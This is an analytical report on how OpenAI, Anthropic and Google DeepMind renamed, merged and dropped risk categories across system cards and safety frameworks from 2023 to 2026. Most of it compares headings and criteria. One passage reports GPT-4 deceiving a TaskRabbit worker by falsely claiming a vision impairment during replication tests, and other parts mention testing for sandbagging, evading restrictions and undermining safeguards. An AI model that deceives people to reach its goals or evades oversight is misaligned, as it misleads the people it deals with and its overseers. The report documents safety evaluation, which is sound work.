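# How risk categories were renamed, merged and dropped in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind system cards

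## System cards, safety frameworks and the risk lists of 2023

AI developers usually publish a document with each major language model that reports how they tested it, which risks they looked for and which safeguards they added. OpenAI calls it a system card. Anthropic called its 2023 version a model card but now publishes system cards, such as the one for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Google uses both names, and this report uses "card" for either. Developers typically sort possible harms into named risk categories and report their tests under each.

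Since 2023, the three developers have renamed some of their risk categories, merged or divided others, and dropped several. A reader who wants to know whether the risk of AI-written propaganda has grown must first find where each system card covers it and under what name. That search starts with the lists the developers published in 2023.

### Cards and frameworks

Model cards are older than system cards. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, cites a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues for the model card format. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic described model cards as a way to share a model's intended purpose, limitations, training data and performance, and pledged to publish one with every future release. System cards have a wider scope. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 often also analyzes the system around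 the model, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. A content filter can block an answer that the bare model would still give, so testing the model alone and testing the finished product may show different levels of the same risk.

The developer writes the card, chooses the headings and decides what to report under them. Outside testers may supply some of the findings. A card covers one model or family of models, and a small update may not get a new one. For example, when Anthropic released Claude 2.1, which was not a new base model, it added an appendix to the Claude 2 card with a few new honesty evaluations and notes on new functions.

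A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks, and it governs decisions about many models, while a system card describes one. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Neowin's *Inside GPT-4o* reported that, under OpenAI's framework at the time, the company could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and could continue to develop it only if it scored "high" or below. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored low in three of the framework's four categories and medium in persuasion, so OpenAI could release it. Anthropic uses the tests under its own policy to choose the safeguards for a release. Based on those tests, it released Claude Sonnet 4 under the ASL-2 standard, which it had also used for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

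Developers report the results of framework tests in their system cards. Anthropic included the catastrophic risk assessments promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy in the 2024 Claude 3 card, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* contains an evaluation under the Preparedness Framework. None of the three frameworks existed in March 2023, so OpenAI wrote the GPT-4 risk list without a standing policy from which to take the headings, and relied heavily on red teaming for the content under them.

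### How OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4

Red teaming is a structured attempt, by people or programs, to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can find the flaws. The term comes from security work, in which a red team plays the attacker against an organisation's defences. AI developers use both their own staff and outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments* lists deception, jailbreaking (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and misuse such as fraud among the targets of Anthropic's red teams. OpenAI used the term more loosely for GPT-4, to include stress testing and boundary testing, which look for edge cases and other ways to fail. The company wrote in a footnote that it was working towards clearer terminology.

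OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. More than 50 took part, mostly from fairness, alignment research, industry trust and safety, disinformation and misinformation, chemistry, biorisk, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI said it chose these fields mainly because people had already observed risks there in language models and other AI systems, or because users had shown more interest in applying language models there.

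The experts worked with early versions of GPT-4, including one that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given few safeguards, and with forerunners of the version released to the public. Many of the harms described in the card were found in the early model. OpenAI started from a hypothesis about which areas carried the highest risk, had the experts test those areas, and adjusted its view. It repeated this process as it added new layers of mitigation. The experts' findings also helped the company decide which automatic tests to build.

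So the categories came partly from OpenAI's guesses about where the dangers lay. OpenAI had to make those guesses to decide whom to invite, and they limited what the invited people were likely to find. OpenAI also recruited from law, education and healthcare, but no heading in the published list names any of these fields.

OpenAI acknowledged biases in the exercise. It had picked people for their research or experience in the chosen risk areas, which favoured those with higher education or careers in industry. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The company thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour. It also thought its way of finding researchers had probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities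 and at AI firms". If so, risks that mainly worried people outside those groups were less likely to become headings.

### The twelve headings and the evidence under them

OpenAI introduced the list as "some of the specific risks" that it had explored. In alphabetical order, the headings are:

- Acceleration
- Cybersecurity
- Disinformation and influence operations
- Economic impacts
- Hallucinations
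- Harmful content
- Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service
- Interactions with other systems
- Overreliance
- Potential for risky emergent behaviors
- Privacy
- Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons

For five of these categories, the card includes findings that OpenAI attributes to red teamers. On disinformation, they judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. OpenAI also cited published research on GPT-3, an earlier model, and reasoned that GPT-4 would be better at disinformation tasks.

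Red teamers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, a group that later documents abbreviate as CBRN. GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But many of its answers were too vague or faulty to use, and the red teamers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. The section heading also lists conventional weapons, but the red teamers did not test these, and the card mentions them only in a footnote that gives small arms as an example.

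OpenAI contracted outside cybersecurity specialists, who found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of source code but did poorly at building exploits for them. It was more useful for drafting realistic phishing emails, provided the user already had background knowledge about the target.

"Potential for risky emergent behaviors" is the vaguest of the twelve names, and the evidence under it is much narrower than the name suggests. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a test meant to keep out bots, after telling the worker that it had a vision impairment. The group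 judged the model ineffective at autonomous replication. But the group had no access to the final version and could not train the model further for the task, so OpenAI called for more experiments to reach a reliable judgement. The rest of the section relies on published arguments that many kinds of goal give a system reason to seek power.

The fifth heading with red-team findings is "Interactions with other systems". One red teamer gave GPT-4 tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying compounds and checking whether a supplier sold them. The combination found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The section also describes a hypothetical risk that several banks consulting the same model might unintentionally correlate their decisions.

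Two headings are harder to classify. Under "Harmful content", OpenAI reported that "intentional probing" of the early model produced advice on self-harm, erotic or violent material, hateful content, help with planning attacks and instructions for finding illegal content. This was red teaming in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI did not say who did the probing. For bias, it cited qualitative evidence from its evaluation process and again did not name the testers. One example was that some versions tended to hedge when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. The bias heading covers three kinds of harm, but OpenAI concentrated its tests on representation, meaning stereotypes and demeaning associations. For allocation, meaning the distribution of opportunities and resources, it offered mainly cautions and usage rules.

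The remaining five categories draw on other work. OpenAI measured hallucinations, or false or unsupported statements, with automatic and human evaluations. The launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world. The privacy section describes what the model could do with public information, such as linking a university email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code. The section on economic impacts uses existing research and conversations with launch partners, and has no red-team findings even though OpenAI had recruited economists. To study acceleration, the risk that a release might speed up a race between developers and erode safety standards, OpenAI hired forecasters with strong track records. They predicted that a further six-month delay and a quieter communications strategy would each reduce acceleration.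 The discussion of overreliance, or users' excessive trust in the model, is based on argument and some early OpenAI studies.

Red teaming thus clearly accounts for fewer than half of the twelve headings. Because the headings record different kinds of results, a later change to one might reflect a change in testing methods as well as a change of view about the danger. The risks not clearly traced to red teaming are not less serious for that reason.

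OpenAI wrote in a footnote that its categorization "is not intended to represent an optimal, hierarchical taxonomy". It added that the categories are not mutually exclusive, that bias, misinformation and harmful content are often deeply intertwined, and that drawing distinctions between them can narrow the problem. It also acknowledged that such a disclaimer does not stop a list from favouring some perspectives over others.

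The risk categories overlap in the body of the card. The chemistry experiment appears under "Interactions with other systems", and OpenAI refers back to it under weapons. The replication tests included a phishing attack, and phishing emails also come up under cybersecurity. Misinformation, which unlike disinformation involves no intent to mislead, has no heading of its own, but OpenAI mentions it in the section on representation. Anyone who followed a single heading from this card into later ones would miss part of the 2023 evidence.

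### The lists of Google and Anthropic

Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4. It then used model cards mainly as internal documentation, so it described the models' risks publicly in the technical report, where they were spread across several lists. Its impact assessment, which studied likely benefits and harms and guided the rest of the work, focused on six areas: factuality, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biorisk, and representation and inclusivity. The policies that steered development covered child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment, among other domains. Google also tested for dangerous capabilities and gave potential biohazards, persuasion and cybersecurity as examples. The names varied even within the report, from "factuality" to "factual accuracy" and from "biorisk" to "potential biohazards".

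Google's impact assessment drew on academic literature, consultation with experts, unstructured attempts to find new vulnerabilities, and similar exercises elsewhere in the industry. For the industry exercises, Google cited publications by OpenAI and Anthropic and its own report on PaLM 2, the model that preceded Gemini. Agreement between the 2023 lists is therefore weak evidence that each company identified the same dangers independently.

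Google described red teaming by specialist internal teams, which covered the policy areas and security, and stress tests by outside groups, but it reported no findings for specific risk categories. It gave detailed figures only for factuality. Further training cut the share of inaccurate answers by Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model, from 7.9% to 3.4% on a set of fact-seeking questions. To write training examples, Google used a list of about 20 types of harm that was more detailed than the published policy areas. It named only a few of these types, such as hate speech and medical advice.

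*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an independent assessment, scored what developers disclosed about their models, giving a one or a zero on each indicator. OpenAI got credit for describing GPT-4's risks, for demonstrating them and for a third-party evaluation. Anthropic got credit for describing the risks of Claude 2, its main model of 2023, and for a third-party evaluation, but not for a demonstration. Google got none of these three points for PaLM 2, but it was the only one of the three developers to get credit for an evaluation of unintentional harm that outsiders could reproduce.

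Anthropic named only a few, broad risks around the release of Claude 2 in July 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company had tried to make it harder to draw offensive or dangerous outputs from the model, and quoted the company on an internal red-teaming evaluation. "Dangerous outputs" could cover much of what OpenAI had listed separately as harmful content, weapons and cybersecurity. *Claude 2*, Anthropic's announcement of the model, warned of inappropriate responses and advised against using the model where physical or mental health and well-being are involved. The updated evaluations in the appendix for Claude 2.1 add honesty, which is close to what OpenAI called hallucinations.

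The table sorts these headings and topics by the evidence behind them. Anthropic's column is based on its statements around the Claude 2 card, so a risk missing from the column may still appear in the card itself.

| Basis | OpenAI: GPT-4, March 2023 | Google: Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | Anthropic: Claude 2, from July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Disinformation and influence operations; Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons; Cybersecurity; Potential for risky emergent behaviors; Interactions with other systems | Child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, harassment, security (no findings by heading) | Offensive or dangerous outputs |
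| Probing or qualitative tests, testers not named | Harmful content; Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service | None | None |
| Developer's own tests or observations | Hallucinations; Privacy | Factuality (with figures); potential biohazards, persuasion, cybersecurity (without figures) | Honesty |
| Literature, forecasts, consultation or argument | Economic impacts; Acceleration; Overreliance | Harmful content, biorisk, representation and inclusivity (areas of the impact assessment) | Use where health or well-being is involved (a caution to users) |

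Google soon reworked its headings in a longer edition of the Gemini report, which has a table of five dangerous capabilities: offensive cybersecurity, persuasion and deception, self-proliferation, situational awareness, and CBRN risks. Each now had a summary of tests beside it. For persuasion and deception, Google studied one-to-one conversations between the models and human participants, with mixed results. For self-proliferation, it tested whether agents built on the models could acquire resources and improve themselves, and they were far from succeeding at most of the tasks. Google ran dangerous-capability tests only on model versions with greater or new abilities, but it ran safety-policy tests on every version it released in its products. How Google classified a risk therefore also determined how often it tested for it.

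## Deciding whether two headings name the same risk

A developer can rename a risk category without changing its contents, or do the reverse. Deciding whether two headings cover the same risk is easier when each category is separated into five parts: its name, its scope, the harm scenario behind it, the test, and the decision that depends on the test result.

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), has a table with four of the five parts for each main category. For the category "Biological and Chemical", the scope is a model's ability to speed up biological and chemical research and open it to more people. The harm scenario at the High level is that people with basic technical training use a model to create known threats, making terror attacks more likely and more frequent. The decision is that OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases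 a model that reaches this level.

Readers have to look in the system cards for the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 322 questions about failed virology experiments. OpenAI treats a score of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get, as a sign that a model may have reached the High level. GPT-6 Astra scored about 56%.

The tests under a heading do not always cover its whole scope. OpenAI's biological and chemical category includes chemical weapons, but OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for the whole category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Most headings in the GPT-4 system card had no release decision tied to them. For example, OpenAI reported how well GPT-4 avoided hallucinations but gave no minimum score for release.

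### Eight kinds of change

Scope and harm scenario should count most, because they determine which danger a category covers. A renamed category still covers the same risk if both stay roughly the same, but if both change, the category is new even if the developer keeps the old name. The table defines the kinds of change on that basis, with examples from OpenAI.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays | Example |
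|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Often the test or the decision | Name, harm scenario and most of the scope | "Cybersecurity", 2023 to 2025 |
| Renaming | Name | Scope and harm scenario | "Cybersecurity" and "Cyber offense", 2026 |
| Split | One category becomes several | Most of the combined scope | "Model autonomy", 2025 |
| Merger | Several categories, or parts of them, become one | Most of the combined scope | "Persuasion", 2023 |
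| Demotion | The decision, which now carries weaker duties | Scope, harm scenario and document | Nuclear and radiological threats, 2025 |
| Relocation | The document, and usually the test and decision | Scope and harm scenario | Persuasion, from the framework to usage policies, 2025 |
| Removal | The category leaves a document | Nothing in that document | Persuasion, 2025 |
| Return | A dropped category reappears, perhaps elsewhere or under a new name | Most of the scope and harm scenario | "Harmful manipulation", 2026 |

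Persuasion appears twice for 2025 because moving a risk to another document also removes it from the first. Someone who reads only the first document cannot tell whether the developer has moved the risk or stopped reporting on it.

Mergers are easy to miss when a developer combines parts of categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) placed tests of deception and social engineering under Persuasion. The GPT-4 card had put social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information, under "Cybersecurity". The card's best-known case of deception, the message to the TaskRabbit worker, was under "Potential for risky emergent behaviors". Persuasion therefore took in material from at least three of the card's twelve headings, although its name suggests only the one on disinformation.

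### Cybersecurity: the same name with new thresholds

OpenAI carried only one of the twelve headings, "Cybersecurity", word for word into a safety framework. But in December 2023, it narrowed the category to using a model to disrupt the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, and moved social engineering tests to the Persuasion category.

OpenAI also changed the thresholds. In 2023, a model could reach High by developing high-value exploits against hardened, or well-defended, targets without human help. In 2025, OpenAI lowered the requirement to "reasonably hardened targets" for a model that automates whole operations. A model could also now qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. For Critical, the top level, the 2023 text required a model to develop exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects",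 while the 2025 text requires this only for many hardened, critical systems.

The new wording matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed as Critical in September 2026. OpenAI's experts watched the model build working exploits for a browser and an operating-system kernel without human guidance. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw it exploit new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but did not see it successfully attack a fully hardened target. This evidence would hardly establish an ability that extends to all software. Astra might still have counted as Critical under the 2023 definition, because OpenAI has kept word for word an alternative condition about carrying out novel attacks given only a high-level goal.

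OpenAI also replaced the tests. It relied on outside specialists for GPT-4 and later adopted automated exercises, including an internal set of "capture the flag" problems, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. By September 2026 models scored so high on these problems that OpenAI retired them and adopted four public benchmarks, supplemented by two internal ones.

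This still counts as persistence, because the central danger in every version is that attackers use a model to break into computer systems. But the shared name does not mean that a High rating from 2025 is equivalent to one from 2023, and anyone tracking phishing has to look under Persuasion from December 2023.

### Acceleration: one word for two risks

The GPT-4 card attributed acceleration to competition between developers, which might also bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI commissioned forecasts and also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability, concluding that the most likely effect was more demand for rival products in other countries. It listed government innovation policies and export control agreements among the factors that could intensify acceleration.

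In its 2025 framework, OpenAI defined the category "AI Self-improvement" as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that improves the system itself. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

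The tests and the decisions they inform also differ. In 2023 the evidence came partly from forecasters. To test self-improvement, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, and the model scored 78%. The 2023 findings were relevant to when and how to launch a product. A Critical rating for self-improvement would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

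In both harm scenarios, AI may advance faster than the work that keeps it safe, but that is not enough to treat them as the same risk. A quieter launch might calm competitors, but it would not reduce the risk from a model that can carry out research. Comparing only the headings would connect the wrong passages, because the later meaning appears briefly in the GPT-4 card under "Economic impacts". There, OpenAI thought it plausible that AI would speed up technological development, especially of better AI systems.

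### Matching the twelve headings to later frameworks

The same reasoning can produce a count of categories. OpenAI had four categories in December 2023. In April 2025 it had three Tracked Categories, which it tests at each covered release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has four.

A GPT-4 heading matches a later category by name only if the wording is the same, and by content only if the later category covers the main harm scenario under the GPT-4 heading.

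| GPT-4 heading | December 2023 | April 2025 (Tracked only) | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cyber offense |
| Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons | CBRN | Biological and Chemical | CBRN |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Persuasion | None | Harmful manipulation |
| Potential for risky emergent behaviors | Model autonomy | AI Self-improvement (doubtful) | Loss of control |
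| The other eight headings | None | None | None |
| **Matches by exact name** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Matches by content** | 4 | 2 or 3 | 4 |

It is fairly safe to treat the weapons headings as naming the same risk, although every later category is narrower than the GPT-4 heading. None of the later categories includes conventional weapons, and the 2025 Tracked Category also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. The 2026 name includes nuclear and radiological weapons again, but the tier at which a model gives novices meaningful help still covers only biological and chemical threats.

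Persuasion is broader than disinformation, since it includes scams and marketing. The two still count as a match because OpenAI tied the High level of persuasion risk to influence over elections. In 2026, OpenAI named influence operations in the definition of harmful manipulation, so matching that category to disinformation takes less interpretation.

The doubtful match is between AI Self-improvement and the GPT-4 section on emergent behaviors. In December 2023 OpenAI placed replication, which the Alignment Research Center had tested in GPT-4, under Model autonomy. When it divided that category in 2025, it moved replication to the Research Categories, which cover risks still under study, so the count excludes it. OpenAI made self-improvement a Tracked Category, but the GPT-4 section contains no test of AI research. The match fails if the two headings must cover similar abilities, but it may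 hold if more weight goes to the loss of human control, which OpenAI mentions as a possible result of self-improvement.

The GPT-4 system card's heading "Interactions with other systems" could arguably be matched to the CBRN category in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The Critical level of that category included a model connected to laboratory equipment, which resembles the GPT-4 experiment with chemistry tools. But the heading also covered banks making correlated decisions and harmful feedback between systems, and no framework category includes those.

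Matching headings by name misleads about when their contents changed. OpenAI rewrote the High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity between 2023 and 2025, while the name stayed the same. In 2026 the count of matching names falls to zero, but the upper two tiers of "Cyber offense" repeat the 2025 thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI also kept using the old name in 2026. The Preparedness Framework stayed in use alongside the new document, and the GPT-6 Astra card, published four months later, still has a subsection on cybersecurity.

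The number of categories limits the content count, because four categories can hardly match more than four headings one to one. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted a "relatively compact set" of categories. The count dipped in 2025 partly because the list had only three categories.

### Comparing one card with another

A more serious objection is that the count overstates what OpenAI dropped, because a system card and a safety framework serve different purposes. The GPT-4 card covered a wide range of safety problems. The 2025 framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Hallucinations would rarely meet that standard. OpenAI added in a footnote that it also works on many less severe risks. Its frameworks also use different thresholds. The 2026 framework includes risks that a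 model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident.

The objection is sound, and comparing the GPT-4 card with a later card addresses it. The main body of the GPT-6 Astra card has ten sections, not counting appendices on other products. Only "Hallucinations" has exactly the same name as a section in the GPT-4 card. Cybersecurity has a subsection called "Cybersecurity Capabilities".

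Five of the twelve GPT-4 headings have a counterpart in the Astra system card when compared by content. Two of these cover hallucinations and cybersecurity. "Harmful content" matches "Safe Completions", where OpenAI tested responses to conversations about subjects including self-harm and violence. The weapons heading matches "Biological and Chemical Capabilities". "Potential for risky emergent behaviors" matches "Alignment" more loosely, because the GPT-4 tests were about replication, whereas OpenAI mainly examined whether Astra would get around restrictions or deceive its users. "Interactions with other systems" may also match a subsection on unintended communication between AI agents, which would make a sixth.

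The other six (bias, disinformation, privacy, economic impacts, acceleration and overreliance) have no heading. OpenAI did test for "emotional reliance", but that concerns users' attachment to a model, not their trust in its answers.

A missing heading does not prove that OpenAI stopped working on a risk. The Astra card mentions filtering personal information from training data but has no section on privacy. Several of its main headings, such as "Robustness" and "Monitorability", describe properties of the model or its oversight rather than kinds of harm, so evidence about one harm can be spread across sections. For example, tests of whether users can jailbreak the model into helping with biological threats are under "Robustness", not in the section on biological capabilities.

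The difference in purpose therefore explains why two of the eight headings, hallucinations and harmful content, have no match in the frameworks. It may also explain a third, interactions with other systems. The other five, bias, privacy, economic impacts, acceleration and overreliance, are missing from both sets of headings. Disinformation has a counterpart in the May 2026 governance framework but no heading in the September 2026 card. This fits OpenAI's stated view that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

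## How safety frameworks admit and exclude risks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all changed the risk lists in their safety frameworks, but no version has had more than five main categories. Most harms that the companies discuss in their system cards therefore never fall under the rules that can delay or block a release.

The table gives the categories in each main version. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the latest the companies list. For Anthropic's first version, the table shows what the company tested in Claude 3, according to the IAPS policy paper *Responsible Scaling*. The entries for Google's first two versions follow the summaries in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* by AGORA, an archive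 of AI policy documents.

| Framework and version | Date | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation; biological; cyber |
| Version 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development |
| Versions 2.1 and 2.2 | March 31 and May 14, 2025 | The same two areas, each now with two thresholds |
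| Versions 3.0 to 3.4 | February 24 to July 8, 2026 | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production; novel chemical/biological weapons production; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated R&D in key domains |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 18, 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy |
| Version 2 | April 15, 2025 | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
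| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | Cyber offense; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning R&D |
| Version 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Misuse; deceptive alignment |
| Version 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment (exploratory) |
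| Version 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D and misalignment |

All three developers now cover biological weapons and AI systems that speed up AI research, but they agree less on the rest. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for cyber abilities, but cyberattacks were not among the two thresholds it set in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024, and they are not among its current four. Google has a category for manipulation, OpenAI has one only in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements, and Anthropic has none. The three companies build broadly similar models, so these differences probably come more from how each company chooses its categories than from what its models can do.

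### Tripwires and unknown risks

In December 2023 OpenAI described its first list of risk categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A tripwire is an ability that a model would need before a catastrophe could happen. For example, OpenAI regarded autonomy as a precondition for a model to copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources, so it hoped that monitoring autonomy would give early warning of several disasters.

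OpenAI also had practical reasons for separate categories. It could adapt a model to one kind of misuse and test the worst case, hire specialists for each field, and guard against one danger without restricting everything else. Its rules took effect when risk rose in any single category, so low scores elsewhere could not offset a high one.

Capability thresholds only address harms that begin with a new ability. This limit applies well beyond OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, lists capability thresholds among the elements they share. But some harms can grow while a model's abilities stay the same. If ten times as many people rely on the same model for medical or financial advice, its mistakes can do far more damage without the model crossing any capability threshold.

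OpenAI wrote that its list of risk categories was almost certainly incomplete, and it made its Preparedness team responsible for a permanent search for emerging risks and "unknown unknowns". To add a category, the team had to make a case that included the evidence for and against. The case went to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, and then to the company's leadership, whose decision the board could reverse. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* also asked the public for ideas, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best proposals for unusual but plausible kinds of catastrophic misuse.

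OpenAI did not expect to predict every risk. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry argued that some risks appear only when the public uses a model in ways its makers did not foresee, which was one reason to release models carefully and learn from the results. This approach suits harms that appear early and that the company can still correct. It is risky when an attack could kill thousands of people the first time it succeeds, and it may miss damage that builds up over years.

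### The five criteria of April 2025

OpenAI next revised the framework in April 2025, its first changes since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI now set out five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's safety framework. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if it creates a risk that meets all of them:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
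- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model, or account of how the harm would happen, ends in severe harm.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

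A capability that fails a criterion can still become a Research Category if it might contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for these categories, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

The **plausible** criterion excludes little by itself, because the severity criterion also requires a plausible threat model. But it counts against harms with many small causes, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read, which nobody may be able to trace to a particular model. It also favours dangers that specialists have already studied, because they have worked out the steps from a model's answer to a disaster.

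A risk can fail the **measurability** criterion because the science is immature, even if the danger is great. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological threats a Research Category partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The argument for the criterion is that a company cannot base a release decision on a threshold if it cannot tell whether a model has reached it.

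Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep some categories that are hard to measure. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Citing a securities filing, Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected and not on what it had observed in current models. Google DeepMind labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory". It may use evidence about its own rate of progress, as well as tests, to judge how far its models speed up AI research.

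A category can also become harder to measure as models improve. Many tests can show that a model is still below a threshold but cannot prove that it has crossed it. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and had to rely on more subjective judgement than it wanted. Read strictly, OpenAI's measurability criterion could exclude a risk just as it became serious, but OpenAI has not read it that way. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model, and it treated this uncertainty as a reason for concern.

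OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a chemical attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would probably not count. Discrimination and loss of privacy would not count either, unless they led to harm on that scale. OpenAI mentioned this definition when it explained why persuasion did not meet the criteria.

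However, the definition does not require a single event, so the severity criterion does not exclude every harm spread thinly over many people. For example, if an AI product cost a billion people $200 each, the total would be $200 billion.

The **net new** criterion can cover harms that existed before frontier AI, such as fraud, propaganda and hacking, because an outcome also counts as new if AI makes it much cheaper or puts it within reach of different people. For example, a government could already run a large propaganda campaign in 2021. If a model let one person run the same campaign for a few hundred dollars, it could meet the criterion.

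The baseline also matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's, each might seem to add little, even if the total increase over five years was large. A fixed date such as 2021 avoids this. Google DeepMind compares its misuse thresholds with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a later baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Some of the help that Google DeepMind counts as new might therefore already be part of Anthropic's baseline.

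OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" excludes more slow harms than its other criteria do. If AI lowered wages over ten years and cost workers hundreds of billions of dollars, the harm would be severe, and economists could measure at least part of it. But governments could respond with taxes, training or benefits, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the harm was neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

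A slow harm can still qualify if it has no feasible remedy. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it considers a rapid acceleration in AI abilities potentially irremediable. The criterion sets no time limit for "immediately" and gives no test for whether a remedy is feasible. For example, a remedy that depends on a new law may be feasible in principle but never be carried out.

Google DeepMind keeps manipulation in its framework, although it expects manipulation to do damage more slowly than some other threats and thinks society can defend itself to some extent. It cites both points to argue against very costly security for the models. OpenAI could also have set lighter requirements for slower harms instead of making speed a condition for inclusion.

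### The case for a short list

OpenAI argues that a high bar for including risks gives the most severe ones attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants to keep its safety policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that Google sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance.

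The best reason to keep the list of risk categories short is that the rules for them are demanding. OpenAI must halt development at a Critical threshold, and it could hardly do that over hallucinations, because language models still produce them. If a company applied the same rules to every known harm, it would probably have to weaken the rules.

This argument is weaker if the excluded risks have no comparable protection elsewhere. A usage policy restricts how customers use a model, but it does not usually require the developer to test for a particular harm or hold back a release. Monitoring may be enough for scams, which leave victims and evidence, but it is less suited to overreliance because a user who trusts a wrong answer may never report it.

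Outside reviewers had mixed views of these choices. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the more sensible structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but called the framework underspecified and "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks".

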